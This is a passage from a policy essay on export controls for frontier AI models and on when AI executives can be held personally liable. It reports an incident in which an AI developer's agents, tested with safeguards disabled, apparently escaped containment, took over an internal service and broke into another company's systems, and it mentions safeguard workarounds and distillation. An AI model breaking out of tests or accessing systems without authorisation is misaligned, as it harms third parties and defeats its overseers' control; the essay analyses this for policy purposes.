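The timing fits, but ITAR was only one of several things that changed. The telecommunications boom collapsed in 2001, and orders for commercial satellites fell sharply. European manufacturers were also improving and merging into larger companies. Only a few dozen large commercial satellites are sold even in a good year, so a few contracts can change the figures considerably. By 2013, before the reform took effect, the American share of revenue was back to about 70 per cent. Much of that revenue came from US government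 orders, which foreign companies could hardly compete for, so the overall share is a poor guide to how American companies were doing with foreign customers.

When surveyed, American space companies told the Commerce Department and the Air Force that export controls had cost them about $2.4 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. In a later Commerce survey, companies estimated their losses for 2009 to 2012 at about $1 billion to $2 billion. These estimates may be too high, because companies have an obvious reason to blame the government for lost contracts. Still, Eutelsat and others bought satellites marketed mainly as having no American parts, which is hard to explain unless ITAR was driving some customers away. ITAR probably caused some of the fall of about twenty percentage points, but not all of it.

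The Pentagon came to share some of the industry's concerns because it depended on the same suppliers. In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could leave the USML without harming national security. Congress allowed the move in January 2013, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list. Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China, including for launch.

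### The case for the controls

Defenders can point out that the restriction on China achieved its immediate aim. Launches of American-built commercial satellites on Chinese rockets effectively ended after 1999. China also lost most other Western customers, since nearly every Western satellite contained American parts, and it had to rely more on its own satellites. SinoSat-2, the first of a new large Chinese design, failed soon after launch in 2006. Another, sold to Nigeria, lost power and failed in 2008 after about eighteen months in orbit. Western technology might have prevented such failures, though new designs often have them anyway.

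Jet engines are a better example of how slowly know-how can spread. Western countries have refused to sell China military engines since 1989. China bought Russian fighters and could take their engines apart, yet it depended on Russian engines for many of its own fighters well into the 2010s. Its engineers could copy the shape of a turbine blade but did not know how to cast metal that would survive the heat. A control on a finished product is much more useful when the knowledge to make it is scattered across factories and experienced staff.

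A delay of a few years can be valuable even if a rival eventually catches up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave companies time to repair their software, is based on this idea. But if nobody repairs the software, the delay only postpones the attacks.

The satellite controls also show that a commercial loss may have little effect on a state's military ambitions. China put its first astronaut in orbit in 2003 and built its own satellite navigation system while the ban was in force.

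### Does the copying argument apply to AI?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites the encryption controls to argue against relying on restrictions on open-weight models. He thinks export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace but badly on software that anyone can copy. Weights are files, so he expects controls on them to fail as the encryption controls did. He also expects users who lose access to open models to turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised copies and suppliers in countries with weaker rules. He would instead regulate chips by requiring built-in, tamper-resistant parts that record large training runs.

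The argument is persuasive for weights that are already public, because a licence requirement would not recover copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. A one-gigabit connection can download that in a little over three hours.

Copying is a smaller part of the problem with closed models. Snuffle fitted on four pages, and a good programmer who understood the mathematics could write something similar without seeing it. Nobody can write down a frontier model's weights from a published description, because the weights are the result of an enormous calculation. Training even Meta's older Llama 3.1 would have taken a single Nvidia H100 chip about 3,000 years at a realistic speed. To train a frontier model, a company needs thousands of such chips, a great deal of money and people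 who have done it before.

Model weights also take more hardware to use than encryption software. PGP ran on a home computer, but Kimi K3 would need at least eighteen H100s just to hold its weights in memory. Smaller models run on laptops, as Gomes points out, but they are not frontier models.

A developer can also keep a closed model secret, whereas Diffie and Hellman published their method before the government could do much about it. But mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept it classified, and academics still rediscovered it within a few years. Rivals may likewise train an equally capable model without stealing anything. How long that takes matters more than how fast a file can be copied, and for now open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

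Gomes cites only a paper by Kehl and colleagues for the failure of the encryption controls, and he does not discuss the delay the controls may have caused. Satellites are a problem for his distinction between goods and software, because they are physical, expensive and easy to trace, yet controls on them still drove customers to foreign suppliers. Whether foreign suppliers can offer a good substitute seems to matter at least as much as whether the product is software.

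Much of his evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight concerns other policies. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a strong model despite American chip controls. Both are failures of hardware controls, the kind he thinks more promising. He could answer that chips with built-in monitoring would be harder to misuse, but he concedes that older chips without it would keep running for years. He also cites a survey about workplace rules, in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. He accepts that export controls and licensing can reduce real risks from models with extreme capabilities, so he is closer to supporters of controls than his title suggests.

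### Which lessons carry over

Both precedents suggest controlling weights before anyone publishes them. Measures against theft and rules on transferring closed weights abroad would help do that, but requiring a licence for a model that people can already download would be almost pointless. Training methods may deserve as much protection as the weights, because China gained know-how from Loral by reading its engineers' analysis of a crash.

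A control should also be narrow. Under ITAR, satellite manufacturers needed permission to export parts that were not secret, which gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American suppliers altogether. Requiring a licence for every chatbot user abroad could have the same effect. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June now have a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model ready, even if it is worse.

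Congress wrote the 1999 satellite rule into law, so officials could not lift it when foreign products improved, and it lasted more than fifteen years. An AI model can be out of date within months. A control on a model should therefore expire unless officials can show that foreigners still lack an equivalent.

The export-grade browsers are a warning about the compromise of selling foreigners a deliberately weakened model. A developer might sell a German hospital a version that cannot look for software flaws, so that hackers could not misuse it. The hospital could not then use the model to check its own systems, while an attacker could use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

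## Would export controls on frontier models prevent the harms they are aimed at?

Export controls can prevent a harm only if it depends on a foreigner getting a model or something a model writes. They are therefore a reasonable tool against hostile states but a weak one against theft and ordinary misuse, and they do almost nothing about harm caused by a developer's own agents or managers. Even against hostile states, they would mostly cause delay, because rivals are only months behind the best American models.

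### Theft of weights

Export controls would add little deterrence against spies who steal a model's weights. Spies would not apply for a licence, and the theft is already a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, with up to fifteen years in prison if it benefits a foreign government. The added deterrence would be even smaller for a hacker who stays in Beijing, where US authorities cannot arrest him.

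A licence rule can make theft harder by setting conditions. BIS could let a developer store weights in a foreign data centre only if the operator encrypts them, logs every access and limits who may open them. It could require similar precautions before foreign staff work with the weights. But these conditions would not protect a copy in Virginia that only Americans handle. A law requiring every frontier developer to meet a security standard, whether or not it exports weights, would cover that copy too.

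### Use by hostile states

Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve customers in China, so a licence requirement would mainly add criminal penalties to an existing company policy. Determined spies can evade both the policy and a licence requirement. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary commercial accounts, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nationality rules are hard to enforce account by account.

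Limiting access probably works better against distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), because distillation takes many queries, which a developer is more likely to notice. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

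*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, says that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. Anthropic acted without a licence requirement, so the episode is some evidence for restricting suspicious users, but not for doing it through export law.

### Misuse by customers

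Most people who misuse a model are not foreign agents, and a customer's nationality is a poor guide to their intentions. A ban on foreign access would leave an American fraudster's account open but close the account of a German hospital checking its own network. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, notes that nothing in the June order prevented an American from querying Fable 5 and forwarding the results to a foreigner.

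Criminals who lose access to an American model can download a Chinese one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that a Beijing company released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

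Developers can do more about misuse by monitoring what customers ask for than by checking their passports.

### Harm that needs no export

The Hugging Face intrusion in July showed that a developer's agents can do harm before the model has any customers who would need an export licence. An export rule might apply if an agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, but that did not happen in this case. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's public release and neglect how developers deploy it, which is where the July failure occurred.

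A manager who skips a safety test also does not break any export rule if the company releases the model only domestically. The threat of an export-control letter may still make the manager more careful. The June order gave the government leverage over how Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, released later models, though nobody has shown that this prevented any harm.

The threat could also make developers less open. Amazon told Anthropic about a way around Fable's safeguards, and within days the government had forced the model offline. Another developer that finds a similar flaw now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

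### How far behind are the alternatives?

How much it helps to deny access to a model depends on what other models people can use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In Epoch's comparison of countries, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

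CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have both tested individual Chinese models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British results for hacking tasks. The two bodies tested Kimi K3 together in July and describe the results as preliminary (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Source | Models compared | What the tests cover | Gap |
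|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | Broad index of capabilities | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | The same index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | Overall capability | About 6 months |
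| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | Hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier closed models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 and leading US models | Writing exploits and attacking a simulated network | "Significantly below"; no figure in months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Overall capability | 6 to 7 months |

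CAISI expresses a gap in months by estimating each model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty, then finding when American models had the same ability. In its statistical model, the probability of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success.

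DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50 per cent chance of solving. A lag of eight months can therefore make a large practical difference.

Estimates of how far V4 Pro is behind depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, while CAISI estimated eight. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers could not have trained on the unpublished questions.

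The same caution applies to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, which reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent. That figure compares a DeepSeek score of 81.1 on a test called LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4. Two models with similarly high scores on a test may still differ greatly on harder work.

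Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models at the kind of work that had prompted the June controls, although it beat Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages and other user interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated that win as resetting the race. A week later, the government testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

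The trend is uncertain. Through most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking tasks, and by mid-2026 it had shrunk to between four and seven. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the overall gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. This projection appeared about a week after the new rule on rented chips, too soon for the rule to have affected finished models. If the gap widens for those reasons, the cause would be chip controls and technical defences, not licences for using models.

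Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for now. It may understate the difference between what American developers have and what everyone else can use, because most of these comparisons start from public release dates. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to selected companies two months before the public got Fable.

### What would a delay of four to eight months buy?

Few analysts expect export controls to permanently keep a capability from rivals. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will find a way around any single point of control. Neither argument settles whether a temporary delay would be worthwhile.

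Suppose an American model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and a hostile state will have an equally good model in four to eight months. Defenders with access to the American model can fix 150 flaws a month. If the hostile state takes four months, they will have fixed 600, leaving 400 for it to exploit. If it takes eight, they will have fixed all 1,000 with more than a month to spare.

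That result depends on several assumptions:

- **The control covers every comparable model.** If one American developer has to stop serving foreigners while another sells them something just as good, there is no delay. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce the examples that had worried the government.
- **The state stays locked out.** If it gets in through a front company after one month, defenders have fixed only 150 flaws.
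- **The control lasts.** The June restrictions lasted eighteen days, which is between 7 and 15 per cent of the four to eight months.
- **Defenders keep their access.** If foreign companies maintain half of the software and the ban cuts them off, defenders fix 300 flaws in four months instead of 600, and the foreign half goes unrepaired however long the ban lasts.

The delay also has to be worth what the ban costs. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that cost, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the ban costs $200 million a month in lost sales and weaker defences abroad, plus a one-off $1 billion in lost trust. The total would be $1.8 billion over four months or $2.6 billion over eight.

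NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. To break even, the ban would have to reduce the chance of an attack on that scale by 18 percentage points over four months, or 26 points over eight. This seems too much to expect when attackers can use other models that are only months behind. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which attackers can exploit without the best model.

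The answer changes for a much worse attack. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, reducing its probability by less than 0.3 percentage points would be enough to justify the ban. People who agree on the size of the capability gap may therefore still disagree about export controls because they differ on how bad the worst attack could be.

Extra time could be useful for more than repairing software. Amodei has argued that a lead over China gives American developers "the breathing room we need" to slow down and work on safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, developers will never use the extra time to slow down, and the control will not provide this safety benefit.

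### Can the government enforce a control on software?

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the warehouse where it is supposed to be, but they cannot do this for a model on the internet. Customers can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and Anthropic did not ask users for their nationality when they registered. R Street concludes that the June order was impossible to comply with.

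But Anthropic did comply, by switching off both models for everyone that same evening. Its control over the servers makes access to the models easier to restrict than access to a machine tool, which the manufacturer cannot disable after shipping. Anthropic had no way to separate Americans from foreigners. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq.

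R Street also says that "know your customer" rules, which make banks verify the identity of account holders, have no legal application to AI companies. The banking statute does not cover them, but export law can impose similar duties, and the November rule on rented chips already requires suppliers to identify their customers' customers. A developer could likewise identify businesses that sign contracts and pay invoices. Checking hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be much harder, and would require them to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

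Passport checks can catch foreigners who use a VPN to hide their location, but an intelligence service can get around these checks by supplying a false passport or recruiting an American. A broad ban would therefore stop most honest foreigners but miss some of the spies it was meant for. A short list of approved institutions, like the one Commerce used for Mythos 5 on 26 June, is easier to enforce because the developer can verify each name.

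R Street's argument is much stronger for open-weight models. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most users will go through a cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July letter in which a group of American start-ups pointed out that cloud companies can verify customers, keep logs and limit heavy use. American cloud companies would have to follow a rule requiring these measures, but Chinese ones would not.

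### The cost in staff, customers and allies

A control that covers deemed exports would heavily affect research staff. According to Qian, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. The share needing a licence would be smaller, because many of these researchers are citizens or have green cards.

So far the United States has been good at keeping Chinese-origin AI researchers. Of 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian attributes this to better access to computing power, more exciting research and pay roughly eight times as high as in Chinese laboratories, and therefore doubts that China will soon gain much from returning researchers. But those who stayed were able to work on the best models, and a licence requirement could prevent them from doing so.

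Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent drop in 2025. Export controls on models did not cause this decline, because none were in force, but they would worsen it unless Commerce exempted developers' own staff, as it eventually did for Mythos 5.

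The loss of customers is harder to measure. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, according to the National Law Review. The Center for European Policy Analysis claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, and Chinese models were gaining users well before June. They are also often cheaper. At its launch, Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The available figures do not separate the effect of the June order from that of price.

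There is better evidence of damage to relations with allies. At a G7 summit lunch in June attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned against an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said doing so would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier models with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built or revived theirs. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to respond to AI in the same way, by building their own, because no assurance of continued access is ever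 fully credible.

Woodward and Rogoyski's evidence suggests that allies will find AI much harder to replace. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses at least 25 times as much. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one survey had a foreign partner, usually American. They conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on course to build frontier models independently.

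Most countries can afford a data centre that runs somebody else's open-weight model, which costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Singapore's national language model and a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates are already built on Alibaba models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries that fear an American cut-off will turn to Chinese suppliers. An ally that does this gets a model Washington cannot switch off, though Beijing could still withhold the next version.

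The US government could reduce this drawback without giving up controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend three steps that it did not take with the June order: publishing its criteria for restricting a model, consulting allies beforehand and keeping access open for allies' cyber defenders.

### The case for controls

The best argument for export controls is that one government can reach every frontier model. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A rival that loses access to one has to use a worse one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls are not futile, because a restriction that eventually fails still "fails slowly", and a country shut out for months suffers real harm. They are worried about allies, but the same reasoning applies to adversaries.

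Export controls are also available immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and calls the use of export controls an "ad hoc legal contortion". Supporters can accept that description and reply that BIS can send a letter in an afternoon, while Congress might take years to write something better.

Companies take those letters seriously because the penalties are severe. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. By contrast, a developer can break a voluntary safety pledge without risking prison or a fine.

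Controls on closed models are also reversible. Officials who restrict a model by mistake can restore access in a few weeks, as they did with Fable, but they cannot recover weights that are published or stolen while they wait. UK AISI warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of cybersecurity risk. If other Chinese developers do the same, restricting an American model could cause a longer delay than the current gap suggests.

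There is a strong case for keeping the power to impose export controls for emergencies. Suppose a developer learned on a Friday evening that its newest model would help anyone attack power grids, and refused to take it down. A letter requiring a licence for foreign access might be the only legal tool that could work before Monday. The case for everyday use is much weaker, because the controls continue to burden allies and staff while rivals catch up.

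The emergency power would also do less to prevent misuse by Americans if enforcement improved. The June letter stopped all use of Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checks nationality could comply with the next letter by cutting off foreigners and leaving the model available to everyone in the United States with an American passport, including anyone who wanted to attack the grid.

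## When can the head of an AI company already be held personally liable?

Export rules did not apply to the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, and commentators disagree about whether any other law could hold the people in charge liable. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) wants executives to face legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. The economist Dean Baker argues in Common Dreams that the necessary laws already exist and prosecutors only have to use them.

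To hold the head of a company personally liable for harm the company causes, a prosecutor or claimant usually has to prove both an act or omission and a mental state. Running the company is not enough in itself. From most to least serious, the mental states are intent, knowledge, recklessness (ignoring a serious risk one is aware of) and negligence (taking less care than a reasonable person would). Serious crimes mostly require one of the first three, while negligence is enough for many civil claims.

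### Taking part in a crime

An executive who orders a crime or knowingly helps commit it is guilty of that crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a helper is guilty only if they do something to further the crime and know beforehand what it involves.

This rule clearly covers fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of an education start-up. The charges concern what she told investors, and would be much the same if her company had sold something unrelated to AI.

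Hiding an incident can also be a crime. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned in 2016 that hackers had copied data on about 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, was already investigating Uber's security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. An AI executive who hid an intrusion from a federal investigation would run a similar risk. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July intrusion soon after discovering it.

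Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether OpenAI criminally aided a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Investigators say the accused student had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about where and when he could cause the most casualties. NDTV's *Can ChatGPT Be Charged In A Murder?* reports that Uthmeier, who opened the criminal investigation, has left open charges against employees as well as the company. OpenAI denies responsibility.

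Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* reports that Uthmeier's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats. The office needs them because a chatbot's answers do not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that a strong case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. Even those documents would not show that an executive meant to help a murderer, so a lesser charge based on recklessness or negligence seems more realistic.

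### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who did not know about the offence. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who headed a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943. The Court reasoned that food and drug law puts the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

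The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, and the next year FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors used the earlier letter to show that he had reason to doubt them, because mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses.

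The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The government had to prove that a violation occurred, that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. If an officer presents evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

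Later defendants have fared worse. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison sentences and $100,000 fines for Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, who helped run it. Salmonella from the company's eggs may have made 56,000 people ill. The DeCosters said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. But they knew the barns and hens had repeatedly tested positive for salmonella, and they had tested the eggs only once before July 2010.

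The three judges in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* disagreed about how far the doctrine goes. The lead opinion found the DeCosters negligent and treated that as enough for a short sentence. Judge Gruender voted to uphold the sentences for the same reason, but he and the dissenting judge, a majority of the panel, agreed that imprisoning a blameless officer for another person's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns. Thomas and Fleder (2016), in *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?*, count the case among the first in decades to examine the doctrine's limits.

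If the doctrine applied to AI testing, the head of OpenAI might be in a similar position to Park, because staff let testing continue after an early alert. But the doctrine depends on a statute that creates an offence without requiring proof of knowledge. Food and drug law does this for adulterated products. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe similar prosecutions under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, which punish some negligent pollution.

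No federal statute makes it an offence to train or test a dangerous model, so an officer cannot be prosecuted under federal law simply for failing to prevent it. The state laws on frontier AI penalise companies, not their officers. An executive could already face a *Park* prosecution over AI software that the FDA regulates as a medical device, but not over a general-purpose chatbot.

Baker compares reckless AI testing to drunk driving. Legislatures have made drunk driving a crime even if the driver hits nobody, but they have not criminalized running a hacking test without adequate safeguards.

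### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, what OpenAI's agents did would probably have broken this law if a person had done it. But prosecutors need a person or a company with the required mental state.

Nearly all the relevant offences in 18 U.S.C. § 1030 apply only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. One requires only that the intruder then obtain information. Another requires that the intruder recklessly cause damage, and carries up to five years in prison for a first offence if, for example, the losses reach $5,000. A separate offence covers knowingly sending code and intentionally causing damage by doing so.

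Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the recklessness offence could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. That may well be reckless, but recklessness is the test only for the damage, and the offence still requires the access to be intentional.

Their best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. But Morris had designed the program to enter other people's computers, and no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's.

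A more recent case concerned Perplexity's agent, which shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. This reasoning helps developers whose customers send agents where they are not allowed. It helps OpenAI less, because OpenAI was running the agents itself in July.

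Charging the company does not solve the problem of proving intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal intent has to come from particular employees. If an agent breaks into a system without the engineers intending it or the chief executive knowing about it, there may be no one, including the company, who can be convicted. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

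Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal case over the July intrusion would succeed. He thinks prosecutors would have to show that the defendant was "substantially certain" the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. That standard is stricter than the usual definition of recklessness but close to what some courts accept as proof of intent. An executive who approved the same test now, knowing that agents had already escaped through the same opening, would face much greater legal risk.

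Victims can also sue under the CFAA, within two years. They must still prove a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. The statute also bars claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face would do better to sue under ordinary negligence law.

### Negligence claims against an individual

Executives are liable for civil wrongs they personally take part in, even if the company is also liable. The leading California case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a resident of a housing complex put up her own outdoor lights. The board ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her on the night she disconnected them. The California Supreme Court let her sue the board members personally.

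Under that decision, directors can be liable for authorising or taking part in the harmful conduct. They can also be liable for negligently failing to act on a hazard under their control that they knew or should have known about. Courts apply similar principles to officers.

An executive would be an obvious defendant if they personally approved the July tests with safeguards disabled, or if they knew of signs that agents had taken over an internal service and let testing resume. An executive who had never heard of either the tests or the signs would be much harder to sue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not grasped the early signs, so a claimant would have to prove that they had, or persuade a jury that they should have.

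It may be easier to show that an AI company was careless than to show that a particular executive was. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), points out that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without examining the software. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that escapes a test. But it would suggest only that the company was at fault, and a claimant would still need documents or witnesses to connect an executive to the mistake.

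Claimants also have little financial reason to sue an executive personally, since the company has more money. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that the company would not take legal action for now. In November four non-profits filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco over incidents in which AI models acted without human control. They sued companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups, but no executives.

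### Shareholders and the duty of oversight

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to oversee the company. This duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), which arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach the duty if they never try to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore the reports. Shareholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

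These claims usually fail, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety, although ice cream was all the company made. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, and it later settled for $60 million. Keeping models contained is arguably as central to a frontier developer's business as food safety is to Blue Bell's.

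In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers have the duty as well. McDonald's shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Officers must normally watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. A few weeks later the judge dismissed the case, partly because the decision to sue Fairhurst belonged to the board.

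That outcome shows how little this duty offers the public. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf and usually have to show that the directors could not be trusted to decide whether to sue. Any damages go to the company, so if OpenAI's shareholders won a claim against its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI would receive the money and Hugging Face would get nothing. OpenAI also had a monitoring tool and an incident-response team in July, so its directors could say that a reporting system existed.

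There is little AI safety law, which makes such oversight claims even weaker. Delaware judges are much more willing to punish directors for ignoring legal violations than for misjudging a business risk. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, noting that the shareholders had not alleged that the directors let the company break the law.

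### Regulators and state attorneys general

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company. The FTC brought a case against both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. It alleged that he had hired senior executives for other parts of the business but nobody senior to run security, even after an earlier incident.

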